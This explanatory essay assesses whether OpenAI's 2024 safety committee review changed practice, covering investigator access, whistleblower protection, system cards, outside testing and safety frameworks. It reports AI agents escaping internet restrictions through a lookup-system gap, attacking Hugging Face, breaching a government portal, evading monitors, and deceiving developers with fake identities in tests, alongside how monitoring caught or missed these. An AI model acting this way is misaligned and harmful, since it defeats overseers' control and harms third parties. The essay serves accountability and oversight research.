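After the July attack on Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research were given two days at OpenAI's offices to learn what they could, later extended to six. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt described as often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

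OpenAI also removed some information from the investigators' report. Redwood Research warned publicly that some of it was important and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe it. Readers therefore know that something significant is missing, but not whether it concerns the models, the security system or the people in charge. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their task. This limits how far the two reports can be cited as independent confirmation of each other.

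METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handles redactions better. It states near the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets readers distinguish a harmless cut from one that could reverse a result.

Outside access can also lead companies to fix problems. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026 and found gaps, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

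But assessors mostly examine models and safeguards. None of OpenAI's four current projects covers what the SSC asked for or how its members reached a decision. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve training. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, but it could show how the tests affected a release without revealing whether any director had read the results.

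### Employees who speak out

Employees can provide information that the other sources miss, because they know which meetings to ask about. In the clearest case of an employee correcting a company's account, Daniel Kokotajlo disclosed in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Microsoft initially disputed this but later confirmed it.

This disclosure worked because Kokotajlo made a specific claim about an event at another company, and that company could check it. But it came more than a year after the test, too late to affect the decision. It showed that someone had bypassed a review, but not what the reviewers would have found.

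Most disclosures leave outsiders with two conflicting accounts. In *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*, Ayag quotes an employee who said OpenAI "basically failed at the process" when it tested GPT-4o in one week. The company denied this. Readers could not tell whether the hurry had made the tests worse without the test plan and a list of what staff had left out.

Former staff can also testify in public, as some did before New York City Council in October 2026. One of them warned that safety fixes could be "duct tape that will fall off" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). The speaker has relevant experience and may be correct, but the warning includes no details about a particular review that outsiders could check.

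#### Protection from retaliation

Altman said OpenAI had dropped the exit terms that threatened critics' shares so that people could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Ordinary confidentiality rules remained, and OpenAI cited them when it fired the three researchers in 2026.

SB 53 now protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not list journalists among the protected recipients. It also might not cover an engineer on general server duty, who could easily be the first to notice an escaped agent.

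The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The company must give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, this could let the SSC learn about problems without relying on a launch briefing. Kolter and Paul Christiano are not directors of the company, so the law may not entitle them to these reports. Kolter should still get them under the restructuring agreements, but Christiano has no such right.

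Government investigators can undermine this protection by accident. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama's subpoena asks OpenAI to identify everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The request has no date limit and is not confined to the Hugging Face tests. With such a list, Alabama would know exactly whom to interview, but the company would have to compile the names of its internal critics, including people who had spoken up on the understanding that the matter would stay private. Alabama could get much of the same information by asking for the concerns, their dates and the company's responses, and seeking names only where it needed a witness.

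## How can outsiders judge whether a review changed practice?

Outsiders can judge a review by deciding what they would see if the company had followed each recommendation, then checking for it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) finished its first review in 2024. By this test, the review fairly clearly caused one change, which was to the committee itself. OpenAI has since become more open and let outsiders test more of its work, but it made most of those changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nearly two years after the review, so the attack is probably a better explanation for them.

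### A procedure in six steps

1. Record what the company was doing before the review, so that old work can't pass for new.
2. Turn each recommendation into something an outsider could observe. "More openness" might become "every major model gets a system card on the day of its release".
3. Set a date for the check. If the company hasn't given one, a year is reasonable for a new procedure and two years for a large engineering project.
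4. Gather evidence, and give records and sworn testimony more weight than announcements.
5. Grade each recommendation as kept, partly kept, not kept or unclear. An unclear result is not a pass.
6. Ask whether the company would have made the change anyway.

The evidence may show that the company rewrote a rule, that staff acted differently, or that accidents became rarer or smaller. A new rule does not prove that staff now behave differently, as an incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows.

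A rule OpenAI announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to either dismiss an alert of the most serious class or pause the activity. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The run had not stopped automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. If the alert was in the most serious class, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

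The rule had changed more than conduct had. An agent had still escaped, but OpenAI noticed in minutes instead of the week it had needed in July.

The sixth step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2024 without a review. Timing helps a little, since a change made soon after a review is more likely to result from it than one made soon after an accident. Comparing rivals also helps, because if Anthropic made the same change without an SSC, OpenAI might have done so too. The best evidence would be a dated document in which somebody gives the recommendation as the reason for the change, but outsiders seldom get one.

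### The five recommendations, two years on

| Recommendation | What an outsider should see | Grade in late 2026 | Likeliest cause of any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent governance | No managers on the committee, and some sign that it uses its powers | Kept | The 2024 review, with later help from the attorneys general |
| Stronger security | Fewer staff with access to secrets, people on duty at all hours, a decision on an industry body | Unclear, except for cover at all hours | The Hugging Face attack |
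| More openness | A system card on release day, and prompt disclosure of incidents | Partly kept | The attack, the press and new laws |
| More outside testing | Longer access for testers, and results they can publish | Partly kept | The attack, and competition with Anthropic |
| A single framework | One document with clear launch criteria and the SSC's approval | Partly kept, at best | None needed so far |

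These grades are judgments, and somebody who chose different tests in the second column could reach different ones.

#### Independent governance

The managers left the committee as soon as OpenAI announced the recommendations, and none is known to have joined since. Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay also shows a change in conduct. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether either delay prevented any harm.

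The 2024 review deserves most of the credit for the new membership, but less for Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026, because the restructuring agreements' deadline for a second nonprofit-only director was about six weeks away. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the bare minimum and says it may have been a publicity move. The motive doesn't affect Christiano's expertise, but it matters when deciding whether to credit the review with the change.

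The committee still says little in public. When Christiano joined, Kolter had not commented on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after them.

#### Stronger security

OpenAI's plan to divide up its internal information is hard to evaluate without numbers. A good measure would be how the share of employees who can open documents about unreleased models has changed since September 2024. The closest public statement is probably from August 2026, when OpenAI reported that it was reducing "standing privileges" (permanent access rights) in its research systems. Those could include employees' access rights, but OpenAI was describing how it contains models, and it gave no figures.

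The evidence on round-the-clock staffing is better. The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend in July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The 20 September incident happened on a Sunday, and a person was looking at the alert within minutes. One quick response doesn't prove that somebody is always on duty, and the responder may not have belonged to the security team that OpenAI promised to enlarge in 2024. Still, it shows what staff did, and that kind of evidence is rarer than evidence of the company's plans.

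OpenAI promised only to evaluate the idea of an industry body for sharing news of threats, and it may well have kept that promise. A fairer test is whether AI companies now warn each other about threats. In December 2025 OpenAI described working with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to develop a shared understanding of how people might misuse AI. That work is useful, but slower and more general than a warning about an attack in progress. The forum also dates from 2023, before the review, so the review cannot have led to its creation.

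#### More openness

OpenAI's baseline for publishing system cards promptly was not very good. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the card in August. Its record in 2025 was mixed. The card for deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, came about three weeks after the launch, and GPT-4.1 had no card because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published the card the same day. OpenAI can evidently publish cards on time for its biggest launches, but it still decides which launches are big enough to need one.

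The contents of the Astra card matter too, and some are unfavorable to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A company that wanted only to advertise would have left that out. However, Not For Private Gain cites a report by *The Information*, published two days before the launch, that a technique used in Astra made the model harder to monitor. That report may have made the findings difficult to omit, although OpenAI must have started its tests well before then.

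OpenAI also set up a process for disclosing incidents in mid-September 2026. Outsiders can judge whether such a process changes anything by counting how many days the company takes to disclose an incident. An OpenAI agent got into the Australian health statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. After the new process began, OpenAI published its account of the 20 September incident within six days.

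Two incidents are too few to show a trend, and publishing an account of one's own training run is easier than telling a government about a break-in. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations affected by its agents and expects to spend months looking for more. These cases would provide a better test if OpenAI published the date of each discovery and each notice, because outsiders could then check whether it was getting faster at notifying those affected.

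#### More outside testing

One simple measure is how long METR had access to each model. That period grew unevenly, from about ten days for o1-preview in 2024 to four weeks for GPT-5 in 2025.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in August 2026 to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's hacking ability before release. The value of such testing became clear on 28 September, when the UK's AI Security Institute published results that were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own.

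OpenAI built a baited test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs, and OpenAI reported that Astra never did. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that the institute ran different simulations and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive developers. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so the institute's figures may not predict what it does in real use, though OpenAI's test has the same weakness. A committee that saw only OpenAI's result would have been too optimistic about Astra, and the institute's report came out 25 days after the launch.

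OpenAI's written commitment to outside testing has weakened. Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

OpenAI's embedded assessors are the largest step so far. But Anthropic had just announced a similar arrangement, and competition with it explains OpenAI's step better than a 2024 review does.

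OpenAI had also promised to lead the push for industry-wide standards. Two years later, in 2026, it still described this as future work, writing that it "will work with other frontier labs" on the standards and build a voluntary effort.

### What happened to the single framework?

In 2024 OpenAI promised an "integrated safety and security framework with clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which its Safety and Security Committee would approve. An outsider can look for a single framework document, launch criteria that a model could fail, and a record of the committee's approval.

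The best candidate is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described it as sharper, with stronger requirements for reducing risk. It contains launch criteria, such as the rule that safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, argues that this rule doesn't set a level of assurance and so isn't much of a commitment. OpenAI also kept the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protection.

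There is no public record that the SSC approved the document. The document gives the committee only oversight of the decisions that OpenAI's leadership makes under it.

In May 2026 OpenAI added the narrower Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. A separate document for legal purposes was reasonable, but OpenAI had promised to unify its rules and now described its practices in two documents.

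Then Astra reached a part of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had not finished. The 2025 version defined the Critical threshold without setting out the safeguards a Critical model would need. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI had meant to add these before any model got that far. The order of events was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra in cyberattacks |
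| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for one stage of training |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its safety practices from training to release |

OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

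OpenAI therefore approved its first Critical model before it had written the standard the model was supposed to meet. The safeguards may still have been good. OpenAI's tests used requests designed to get past a model's restrictions, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% was a pass, because nobody had published a pass mark. Not For Private Gain calls the measures improvised, which seems fair, although OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development while it prepared them.

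The later documents don't fill the gap. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but leave out internal use and release. OpenAI wrote then that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The November overview covers all the stages, but it mostly describes what OpenAI does now, which doesn't commit the company to doing the same next year.

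#### GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 shows the problem with vague criteria. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required protections against misaligned behaviour at that level, that OpenAI had not put them in place, and that it had therefore broken California's SB 53.

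OpenAI disputed the claim. It said the framework requires those protections only if a model can also work by itself for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Both OpenAI's reading and the watchdog's are possible, but a company's launch rules should not depend on how it interprets them after the launch. If the SSC had approved clear criteria, as OpenAI promised in 2024, it could have settled the question beforehand, and its record would now show which reading it intended.

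Since May, SB 53's fines have applied to breaches of the Frontier Governance Framework, so a similar argument about the Preparedness Framework would probably carry less legal risk today. OpenAI also needed a document for the European rules, so it would be unfair to infer that it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to reduce that risk.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

Even when a company makes a plainly cautious decision, outsiders may not be able to tell who was responsible. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that a model that gives up less easily when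 it meets an obstacle may also be more likely to overstep.

The decision was bad for OpenAI's business, which makes the safety explanation easier to believe. Jackson notes that it came just before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also argues against the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models had become, saying that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

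Neither account gives the SSC any role. The two requests for delay that Kolter described can't have concerned this model, because he testified in May. Jain's team may have persuaded the executives without help, or a director may have asked an awkward question at a briefing. Or managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the SSC to refuse it. In that case the SSC would have had a large effect, but no record of its actions would show it.

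The pause in training that September raises the same problem. The agent in the 20 September incident was asked to find information about a person who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI permanently stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI later reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

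*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for the second time in about two months because its improvements after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The earlier pause halted reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI gave an unusually specific reason for the September pause. Its safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. According to Mediafax, OpenAI then found other escapes by the same route, and the monitoring system had underrated the seriousness of some of them. That put the second assumption in doubt, and the safety case no longer justified continuing the run.

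This suggests the written safety case mattered more than any person or committee. An outsider can predict that a company with such a document will stop when one of its assumptions fails, and can check whether it does. But somebody had to insist on safety cases, and it is unclear whether the SSC did. Business Standard's long quotations from OpenAI's incident report refer to those responsible only as "we".

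OpenAI's statements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, on the earlier pause, Astra's Critical rating and its release, do not mention the SSC either. TechCrunch reported that same month that the committee has the final say on whether models such as Astra are released. If so, it must have approved the company's riskiest launch up to then, or at least chosen not to stop it.

OpenAI could clear up most of this by publishing a short table, which would not help an attacker. For each delayed model, it could list the original date, the new date, who first asked for the delay, and what changes staff made in the meantime.

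### What the existing scorecards measure

The main public scorecards cover related questions, but none grades the 2024 recommendations. They differ most in how much credit they give for written promises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The totals are weighted, so the researchers' view of what matters most affects the ranking.

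The governance criteria cover decision-making, advisers who challenge decisions, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median score was 20% for governance overall and zero for having an executive in charge of risk, though Anthropic scored 75% on the latter. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The researchers acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice and that they rated whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. They calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Because they rated only texts, a company could reach that score by copying paragraphs without changing what its employees do. Conversely, the SSC's two requests for delay would earn OpenAI no points, because they appear in a trial transcript and not in a framework.

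The rating still has some use, because a company that won't promise an internal audit is unlikely to have a good one, and outsiders can't later check whether a company kept a vague promise. The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development, and that some had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. A published list of changes, with reasons, would help outsiders tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments.

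Not For Private Gain assessed only whether OpenAI has kept the 20 commitments in its restructuring agreements. It rated five "compliant", presumed another eight to be compliant, and found three potentially noncompliant, one partly compliant and one uncertain. The deadlines for the other two had not yet passed.

A written promise sometimes earns full credit here too. The group grades OpenAI "compliant" with its commitment to publish its charter because the charter is on its website. But it notes that OpenAI has given little sign of how it now regards the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. The grade is correct for the commitment as worded, but readers could think it covers more than publication.

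Elsewhere the group looked beyond the written rules. Under the company's legal charter, directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety, but the group rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with this requirement because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The group was right to look at conduct, but the incidents are weak evidence of a breach. Directors could have considered only the mission and still failed to prevent an accident, especially if nobody had told them about the warnings.

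The *OpenAI Report Card*, which advocates published a year after the restructuring, gives the least credit for what exists only on paper. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". This makes it a useful corrective to the academic rating, but its dates are unreliable. Its summary says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own details spread the closures over about two years, and one of the teams, Superalignment, closed 17 months before the restructuring. The card also counts the Preparedness team as dissolved without mentioning OpenAI's denial, which Constantin reported.

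The two OpenAI scorecards differ on the company's mission because they use different baselines. Not For Private Gain looked for changes after the restructuring and rates OpenAI "compliant" on keeping the mission unchanged. The *Report Card* compares the wording with what came before the restructuring and faults OpenAI for removing safety from the mission. Both can be right, but anyone who skips the first step of the procedure, asking what the baseline was, would conclude that one of them had made a mistake.
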